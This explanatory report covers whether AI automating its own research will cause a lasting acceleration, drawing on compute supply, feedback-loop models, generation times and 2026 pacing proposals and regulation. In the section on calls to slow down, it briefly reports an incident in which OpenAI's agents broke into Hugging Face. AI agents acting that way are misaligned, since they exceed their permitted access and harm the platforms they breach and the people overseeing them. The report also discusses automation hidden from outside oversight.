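A company can also get compute from its rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal strengthens Anthropic's money loop but adds no chips to the world's supply. The money loop can therefore look stronger at one successful company than it is across the industry.

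Data centres need power as well as chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures showing that the data centre capacity it rents grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, going from 1.9 to 5 gigawatts would cost about $118 billion upfront.

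Suitable sites are scarce because they need a large grid connection, permits and equipment. Anthropic's programme spreads 1.43 gigawatts over five sites to avoid waiting for any one developer. Construction can be quick once a site is ready, and some of the largest facilities go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Local opposition can stop projects altogether. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. That is small next to annual AI investment of nearly $1 trillion, but cancellations would matter more if concentrated where power is easiest to get.

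The loop can slow research down for a time, because customers and researchers use the same chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for customers and 50 for research. A popular new model then raises customer demand to 80 units. If the company serves everyone, research compute falls to 20 units. A year later, the extra revenue has paid for 60 more units, which can raise research compute from 20 to 80. The company could protect research by raising prices or turning customers away, but it would then usually have less money for the next chips. Todd argued that Anthropic's growth rate in early 2026 was unlikely to last because there was not enough compute to support it.

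### Can the leading companies keep outgrowing the chip supply?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But it finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity must eventually fall to about the same rate, because recent chips make up most of the total. A November estimate already put annual growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold. Additions show signs of slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

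OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's, which a company can do only by using a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 per cent and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it in about three and a half years.

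After that, the leading companies could grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that maintaining fourfold growth would then require AI investment to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Investment was already approaching 1 per cent of the world's annual output in 2026. It could keep growing that fast for long only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, so the feedback loop would have to run through world output rather than just a company's revenue.

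Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and suggests that the end of this trend could slow growth after 2027. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once, but that would again depend on chip supply.

Compute can keep growing even if spending stays flat, because companies can add chips to their existing stock for years and newer chips do more work per dollar. But recent growth came partly from companies taking a larger share of the world's chips and lengthening training runs, and neither trend can continue indefinitely.

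### What slower compute growth would do to algorithms

A slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers use compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research. In the Jones equation, growth in algorithmic efficiency then settles at r times the growth in experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the result for METR's time horizons is:

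growth in time horizon = m × (1 + r) × g

Here m is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1 per cent rise in effective training compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of more training compute, and r is the indirect effect through better algorithms. If g halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

If r is 1 and compute doubles twice a year, algorithmic efficiency also doubles twice a year, so effective training compute grows 4 × 4 = 16-fold per year. If compute growth then slows to one doubling a year, algorithmic efficiency soon slows to the same rate, and effective training compute grows only fourfold per year. A forecaster who assumed that algorithms would keep improving at their old pace would expect eightfold growth.

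Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same but the training compute varies. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to what the model requires, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Because the test holds algorithms fixed, it supports the direct effect of compute but does not test the indirect one.

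They then apply the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI reaches 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had kept growing at its old rate. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. These projections are out of date because they are based on a time horizon that doubles every seven months, while METR's more recent doubling time is 131 days. But OpenAI's compute growth in 2024 and 2025 was roughly in line with the longer trend in training compute. The faster progress therefore probably had another cause, such as better training methods, and time horizons may depend less on compute growth than the formula implies.

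The formula also excludes the software loop by design. If research labour also counts, algorithmic progress needn't slow as much. Suppose labour and experimental compute have equal weights and had been growing at the same rate. If compute growth halves while labour keeps its pace, algorithmic progress slows by a quarter instead of a half. AIs that do research need chips too, but efficiency gains can make up for some of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

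However, algorithmic progress could slow by more than the formula implies, because many past methods help mainly in large training runs.

### When AI improves the chip supply

AI research could be aimed at easing a chip shortage. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought considers what happens as AI takes over the work in three feedback loops, most likely in the order below. Each chance of acceleration is for that loop alone, and room for growth is how much the loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

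| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a model | 50% | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Chip technology | Months to update factories, and many more to make the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 |

Forethought expects AI to take over software work first because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research is harder to automate because it relies on specialist knowledge that engineers at other companies pass on in person, and testing an idea may require physical experiments. Automating chip production also depends on advanced robots, since it involves mining, construction and factory work.

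The loops that start later may be stronger. Each past doubling of hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, although that research used equipment and materials as well as thought. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. This assumes that raw materials don't become too scarce. Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for past shortages, but the probabilities in the table leave out regulation and conflict.

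The estimates of room to grow are much rougher. The software estimate assumes that training an AI as capable as a top human expert initially takes about 100,000 times as much computation as a person needs to learn. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore provide a factor of 10^5, and Forethought guesses that surpassing it might provide another factor of 10^7. For chip technology, it expects a factor of about 100 from current designs and the rest only as chips approach the minimum energy that ordinary computation requires. Chip production could grow by a further factor of 10^9 if it could use all the sun's energy output.

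A weak software loop doesn't rule out a later explosion. Suppose software has an r of 0.7, chip technology adds 0.2 and chip production adds 0.3. AI software research speeds up when AI takes it over, but then slows because r is below 1. The resulting AI can still do chip research, which brings the total to 0.9. Once robots can build chip factories, the total reaches 1.2 and progress accelerates. These chip values are far below the ones Forethought considers likely.

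In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, the explosion needs all three loops. It begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, because each round must wait for new factories, and becomes extremely fast only later. In a "bumpy" scenario, software improvements raise effective compute about a thousandfold and then stall, and the chip loops take over slowly. If software gains instead reached a millionfold or more, they could produce AI good enough to shorten chipmaking delays, and the later loops would start quickly.

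Chip production depends on people, and on investors willing to pay them, until AI and robots can do most of the work. If investors decline to fund a factory in 2026, it can't supply chips several years later, however good AI software has become by then.

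## How much does the time between AI generations matter?

The Jones equation has no delays, but real feedback loops include training runs and the construction of chip factories, which take time. The generation time is how long it takes to go once around a loop, for example from one model to the successor it helped build. Ord borrows the term from the study of epidemics, where it means the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

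Ord's main result is that a singularity, meaning growth to infinity in finite time, depends far more on how short the generations become than on how much each one adds.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

Suppose the speed of improvement is proportional to the square of AI capability, which is a total elasticity of 2. Capability starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 per year. If every gain feeds back immediately, capability reaches infinity after one year.

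Now suppose gains feed back only once a year, when the company finishes a new model. If the old model's capability is C, the new model's capability is C + C².

| Year | Capability | Doubling time over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 1.1 months |

This growth eventually overtakes any exponential, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even if that minimum is only a minute. Ord gets the same result from a smooth equation with a fixed delay, so the result doesn't depend on progress coming in steps.

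Without delays, this intermediate kind of growth is rare. It can occur, for example, if the number of AI researchers grows at a rate proportional to that number times its logarithm, which could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as their number increased. With a minimum generation time, this kind of growth is the normal outcome when total elasticity stays above 1.

In the table, the doubling time falls from a year to about a month while the generation time stays at a year. Doubling time depends on both how long a loop takes and how much capability grows each time, so a loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. METR's time horizons are doubling faster than they used to, but we can't tell from that alone whether companies are training successors sooner or getting more from each one.

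Rising growth rates don't imply a singularity either. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite on every later date.

### How quickly would generations have to shorten?

A singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Generation times must therefore shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, which shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee. The table compares a sequence in which each generation takes half as long as the last (1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on) with one in which generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on.

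| Generations completed | Total time if lengths are 1, 1/2, 1/4 … | Total time if lengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 … |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 years | 1.83 years |
| 10 | 1.998 years | 2.9 years |
| 100 | just under 2 years | 5.2 years |
| 1,000 | just under 2 years | 7.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 years | 14.4 years |

In the first sequence, the total time never exceeds two years, no matter how many generations there are. In the second, it grows without limit, so only a finite number of generations can be completed by any date. After three generations, the totals differ by only a month.

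Ord calls the requirement of a finite sum the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The other requirement is that capability has no upper bound. If both hold, the gains can be small. Capability could rise by 1 in the first generation, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, and still pass every finite level within the two years. If the Zeno condition fails, capability can't pass every finite level in a finite time, however large the gain per generation.

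### Solomonoff's computers that design computers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of how AI progress could shorten the time between generations. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He supposed that AI systems would one day match the whole community of human computer scientists. That would double the total number of researchers, so the cost would halve in two years instead of four, and cheaper computing would buy still more AI researchers.

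How soon his equations reach infinity depends on the budget. They take about 11 years if a year's spending at the starting prices buys a tenth as much research capacity as the human community has. With ten times that budget they take 4.6 years, and with a tenth of it 21.5 years.

Ord gives a simpler version in which AI does all the research and each generation of computers doubles the speed of the researchers who design the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

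Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" but that growth of at least 100-fold in the 11 years seemed very likely. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. Earlier progress had taken radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and his only evidence that more would follow was past performance. Ord adds that each doubling has required more labour and capital than the last, that chips have physical limits, and that a factory needs time to produce a new design.

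Fixed manufacturing time alone is enough to prevent the singularity. Suppose the first two-year generation takes 18 months to design and six months to manufacture, and faster researchers shorten only the design. The generations then take 24, 15, 10.5, 8.3 and 7.1 months, and later ones approach six months but never drop below it. Growth settles into an exponential, with computer speed doubling every six months. After ten years, computers are about 16,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times if every generation had taken two years.

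### Does training time stop the software loop?

The software loop doesn't require building factories, but training new models still takes time. According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in March 2025 training a leading model took about three months, and companies released new ones every one to two years. If every generation of AI researchers needed a three-month training run, each pass through the software loop would take at least three months.

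Forethought's Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay a software explosion without preventing it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. Suppose training takes two months and better algorithms make it 30 times as efficient. The company could cut the next run to a third of that length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If each run is 10 per cent shorter than the last, total training time stays under 20 months, however many runs there are. If each is 25 per cent shorter, it stays under eight months.

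This is the same Zeno condition, and Ord accepts the arithmetic. But he doubts that training runs could keep getting shorter indefinitely, and expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end the approach to a singularity. Eth and Davidson don't claim otherwise. They also concede that the returns to research might not stay above 1 if researchers had to keep using part of their gains to shorten runs.

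Shortening the training runs may slow acceleration only modestly. Forethought estimates that, after full automation and ignoring retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, a sixth doubling would be needed to halve the training time. Total elasticity would fall from 1.2 to about 1.17, and acceleration would take roughly 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios most. In an extreme case where one doubling of software was enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

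That estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. Forethought modelled this case with software progress starting at about ten times its 2025 pace. The table gives the time from full automation until capability reaches infinity in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
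|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or AI can make large gains without retraining. The figures are a rough guide at best. In the model, retraining takes half the compute away from research, so some of the slowdown comes from doing less research rather than from waiting. Training in the model is also continuous, so each gain in training efficiency takes effect as it arrives. Ord's argument implies that if training happened in separate runs of some minimum length, none of the cases with retraining would ever reach infinity.

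Some improvements don't require a long training run. Companies can change a model's prompts, the tools it uses or the software that coordinates its work. They can also fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes much less time than training a new one. Researchers can keep working on the next model's methods while the current one trains, so generations overlap and a company has no single generation time. Eth and Davidson add that the length of a training run is partly an economic choice. When progress is fast, models become outdated sooner, so companies have more reason to finish training early.

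### A singularity and very fast progress

Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out a singularity, but a very short one barely slows progress. If each generation makes AI 10 per cent more capable, one generation a year increases capability by 10 per cent a year, while one a week multiplies it by about 140 a year. Growth is exponential in both cases, so capability does not become infinite in a finite time.

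Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall from human to machine speeds. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth could continue at a fast exponential rate until capability neared some upper limit. The singular equations might describe the first part of that path well. Ord also points out that growth doesn't have to accelerate to be dangerous. If AI made progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of advances would arrive every year.

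The case for a literal singularity is therefore weak, because delays would have to shrink towards zero. Very fast progress only requires delays to become short compared with the time people take to respond, and many steps in software research could become that short.

In Burtsev's model, the time between AI generations doesn't change the reproduction number, so it has no effect on whether improvements amplify. But it does limit how fast they amplify. However much compute or staff a laboratory adds, each cycle can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year with a six-month cycle, or about fivefold with a three-month cycle.

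To estimate how fast an explosion could become, researchers would need to know how long each generation takes and how much AI improves with each one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, recommends studying the two together, since a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

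### Fast loops show up first

Generation times differ enormously between loops. Ord estimates that an AI system can redesign the software that coordinates its own work in seconds, while better methods for the main training run take months to feed back and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades.

Suppose that in January a company's AI finds a better way to organise its coding agents, a better training method and a better chip design. The agents work faster within days. The training method speeds up research in the summer, when the next model is ready, and the chips arrive two or three years later. Someone who measures the company's research speed in March sees only the effect on the agents.

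That measurement could mislead in either direction. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own software soon reaches the limits of the model it runs on. An early acceleration could therefore come from one fast loop that will soon slow down. But slower loops may also have begun, with effects that don't yet show up in the data.

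Delays can also hide a loop that is strong enough to sustain itself. In Burtsev's equations, an improvement makes further progress harder immediately but makes the researchers more productive only after the delay. Until then, the lead over where progress would have been without the improvement shrinks, even when the reproduction number is above one. With a six-month cycle, the first half year of data after an improvement would show only the damping.

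## How might companies' and governments' reactions change the pace?

People react to the pace of AI progress, and their reactions change it. When one company pulls ahead, its rivals may buy more compute, hand more of their research over to AI and spend less time testing new models. This speeds them up and puts pressure on the leader to speed up too, which creates a reinforcing loop. But rapid progress may also alarm a company's managers, its staff or a government enough that they slow development, which creates a damping loop.

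Both reactions occurred in 2026. Which one is stronger depends mainly on how fast each takes effect and how many companies each covers. A company can let its researchers use a new model as soon as it is ready, while a law can take years to pass. If a limit applies to only one company, its rivals can carry on and overtake it.

### How rivals speed each other up

The strength of the competitive loop depends on how strongly companies react to each other. Suppose two companies each raise research spending by 0.5 per cent whenever the other raises its own by 1 per cent. If one of them independently adds 1 per cent, the reactions that follow bring that company's total increase to about 1.3 per cent. If each reacts by 0.9 per cent instead, that company's total increase is about 5.3 per cent. If each reacts by 1 per cent or more, spending keeps rising until money or chips run out.

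Nobody has measured companies' and governments' reactions. Most of the evidence comes from people in the industry, who may find competition a convenient reason not to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among industry insiders that progress may soon have to slow, but that any company slowing down alone would lose out to its competitors. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do.

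Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a country's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to act first. A government that fears this has a reason to speed up its own companies, or at least not to restrain them.

Secrecy affects both loops. When a company hides a better research method, its rivals have to find it themselves, which duplicates work and slows the industry. But rivals who can't see how fast the leader is moving may assume it is moving quickly and speed up in response. Governments can't respond to an acceleration they don't know about, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that companies will automate their research "almost entirely behind closed doors". Chan and colleagues note that companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, so a lot of automation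 could happen before outsiders notice.

### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder notes that they asked for the ability to slow development if necessary, not for a pause.

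In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One of his two reasons was an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to its growing ability to build its successors. This second reason is a direct example of the damping loop, since the acceleration helped prompt a call for restraint.

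*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month and that company leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Yet in October, METR's study of Anthropic found the company improving at about twice its earlier rate. It might have improved faster without the new caution, but the voluntary measures had not restored the old pace.

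Amodei hopes that competition can also spread caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how, when a responsible practice drew recruits to Anthropic, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Those companies then usually became more interested in the practice. He admits that this influence is greatest when Anthropic leads the field, and that Anthropic's lead also speeds the field up.

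That dual role is one reason to doubt that companies should set the pace themselves. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed his plan. Companies may also be unable to agree on limits by themselves because, as Amodei acknowledges, some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

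### A waiting period between models

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The waiting period would directly lengthen the time between generations in the software loop. The table shows the effect if all work on the next model stopped during the wait.

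| Generation time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.5 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4 months |

A 90-day wait makes a 12-month generation a quarter longer, but it makes a one-month generation four times as long. The wait therefore becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, without anyone having to measure the acceleration. The actual slowdown would be smaller than the table shows, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

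Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

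Anthropic has said it will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that waiting this long throughout the acceleration would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using his model, Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. A company can therefore lose much of its lead through a delay that barely slows AI progress.

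David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. His objection is reasonable for mandatory assessments and audits if they apply to small developers. It is weaker for the waiting period, which would restrict companies with the most advanced models and give others time to catch up.

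Lifland has the opposite objection, that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree about how much time safety research needs and whether China would accept a deal.

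### Limits set by governments

The US government had restricted some models before Amodei's essays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities.

Restricting a model's release may or may not slow AI research. It reduces the company's revenue, which leaves less money for chips. But if the company can still use the model internally, it may move chips from serving customers to research, which could speed up research for a while. To slow the software loop reliably, a government would have to limit internal use as well.

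By 4 December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would control:

- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
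- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would affect the pace of progress most directly, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 131 days, they would grow about 18-fold in that time.

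Political support is also uncertain. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". But the White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. The White House can act faster than Congress, but a later administration could drop such a requirement more easily than it could repeal a law.

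### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A company can also commit in advance to treat a certain amount of acceleration as a warning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing risks from more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

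In its early November 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

The same measurements can support either view. Suppose a capability score rose by 10 points one year and 20 the next. The pace doubled, but if the score had once risen by 12 points a year for a sustained period, the new pace is only 1.7 times the fastest earlier rate. If measurement error means the latest rise could be anywhere from 17 to 23 points, the pace is between 1.7 and 2.3 times the previous year's.

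METR compared the year to October 2026 with the previous 12 months, which may not have been Anthropic's fastest period before AI contributed much. Its estimate also concerns well-defined tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. And capability has no natural unit, so measuring the same models on a different scale could give a different ratio.

Deciding how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI is just as hard. In the example, if AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 10 points, AI alone raised the pace to 18 points a year. If it caused less than half, as Tadepalli argues it did at Anthropic, it raised the pace to less than 15. The policy doesn't specify whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only most of the acceleration. There is also no obvious way to classify compute that a company bought because AI had given it more ideas to test.

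Outsiders can't easily settle these questions. Cotra notes that METR's public report omits its reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI, along with most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic has more of the evidence but has a commercial interest in how people interpret that evidence. A company may lose months of preparation if it waits for clear proof of a doubling, but it may lose its lead if it acts on a false alarm.

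### What the September 2026 paper recommends

Chan and colleagues want governments to make such judgements less dependent on the companies. They first recommend that companies report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they supervise AI used in research. Independent evaluators might test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as bank and nuclear regulators already do.

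The figures would help distinguish the effect of AI from that of more compute, but they would also reveal valuable commercial information. Companies might improve the reported numbers without changing what they do, for example by counting small edits as research done by AI. Regulators would also have to decide which companies to include. A threshold low enough to be sure of including a fast-moving newcomer would also burden small developers.

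The second recommendation is to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Besides limiting capability growth, governments could prepare to pause specific AI research in data centres, or require some systems to run on isolated networks. They could also fund safety research and negotiate agreements with other countries, along with ways to verify them. Without verification, each country would have reason to suspect the others of continuing in secret.

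The paper acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that delays would postpone benefits such as new medical treatments. Sacks rejects the case for urgency, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Visibility is easier to defend against that objection than limits, because better data could also show that the fears are exaggerated.

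The third recommendation is to prepare society to adapt, since progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to strengthen medical defences and write emergency plans in advance. Much of this would be useful even if the acceleration proved temporary.

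The paper also suggests using AI to help governments respond faster, which carries a risk. Officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, so a state that automates their work needs fewer people's cooperation to abuse its power. The paper therefore recommends legal limits on government AI, and access to capable AI for citizens and civil society groups so they can detect and challenge abuses.

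## Why can a lasting acceleration and a passing one look the same at first?

Companies and governments need to know whether an acceleration will last, but they may not be able to tell from early data. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the exact form of the feedback, "you can neither rule out nor confirm that an explosion is under way" from measurements over a limited period. He is writing about growth that would reach infinity, but an acceleration that merely lasts is hard to recognise for many of the same reasons.

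### Near the threshold, the paths separate slowly

With each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, the growth rate rises by about 7 per cent if the total elasticity is 1.1 and falls by about 7 per cent if it is 0.9. After ten doublings, the growth rate has doubled in the first case and halved in the second, but the early differences are small. Suppose efficiency is initially growing threefold a year. After one year, it has risen 3.2-fold at 1.1 and 2.8-fold at 0.9. After two years, it has risen 12-fold and 7.3-fold in total.

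Current measurements are too rough to show the first year's difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, but its results range from no growth to 50-fold, depending largely on which models were used to measure the effect of training compute. Error from that choice would mostly cancel out in a comparison between two years, but the yearly gain in capability that compute doesn't explain is also uncertain. Measured with the first family of Llama models, that gain is 0.30 points on the paper's scale, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 to 0.48. In the first year of the example, the growth rate changes by only about a tenth, which is far too little to detect with this much uncertainty.

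There is no good reason to assume that the feedback is far from the threshold, where this problem would matter less. Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency returns is 1.07, and Ord warns that the future is extremely hard to determine from data when the measured values are anywhere near the threshold.

### Limits that have not taken effect yet

A loop can be well above the threshold today and still fall below it later. Tadepalli's definition of a software intelligence explosion excludes temporary accelerations by requiring the growth rate to keep rising however far the technology advances, which no finite record can show. Ord also thinks the outcome depends on how capability affects its own growth over the whole range ahead, since stronger growth in one part of the range can offset weak growth in another. A measured elasticity above 1 is therefore limited evidence for an explosion.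 Ord suggests also looking at how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall.

A ceiling can be almost invisible until progress gets close to it. In the simplest S-shaped curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At a thousandth of the ceiling, growth is 0.1 per cent slower than it would be without one. At an eighth, it is only 12.5 per cent slower, even though just three doublings are left. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of smartphones, whose sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 to around 2015, until the market was saturated.

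People can fit both kinds of curve to the same AI data. METR interpreted its time horizons as exponential growth, and the S-shaped curves it tried began to level off only far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data and found that the turning point had already passed. They were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Progress in 2026 counts against their date, but it doesn't make the method behind the exponential forecasts sound.

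### A one-off gain also raises the pace

A new tool that doubles research speed once also doubles the growth rate, even at a total elasticity of 0.9. The growth rate then falls back to its old level only after efficiency has doubled ten more times.

The table compares a laboratory that gets such a tool with one that gets no tool but has a total elasticity of 1.1. Both start from threefold annual growth.

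| Year | Efficiency gain with the tool, elasticity 0.9 | Efficiency gain without the tool, elasticity 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 5.2-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 3 | 4.1-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 4 | 3.5-fold | 6.0-fold |
| 5 | 3.0-fold | 8.9-fold |

For the first two years, the laboratory with the passing acceleration improves faster than the other. It remains the more efficient of the two for about four and a half years, at which point both are about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start.

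In this example, careful measurements would reveal the decline by the second year because the tool arrives all at once. But researchers usually take time to adopt a tool. If the same tool spreads evenly over a year, the yearly gain rises from about 3-fold beforehand to 4.6-fold and then 5.6-fold, and only drops in the third year, to 4.4-fold. At the end of the first year, someone who attributed the extra speed to the gain in efficiency would estimate a total elasticity of about 1.35 instead of the true 0.9.

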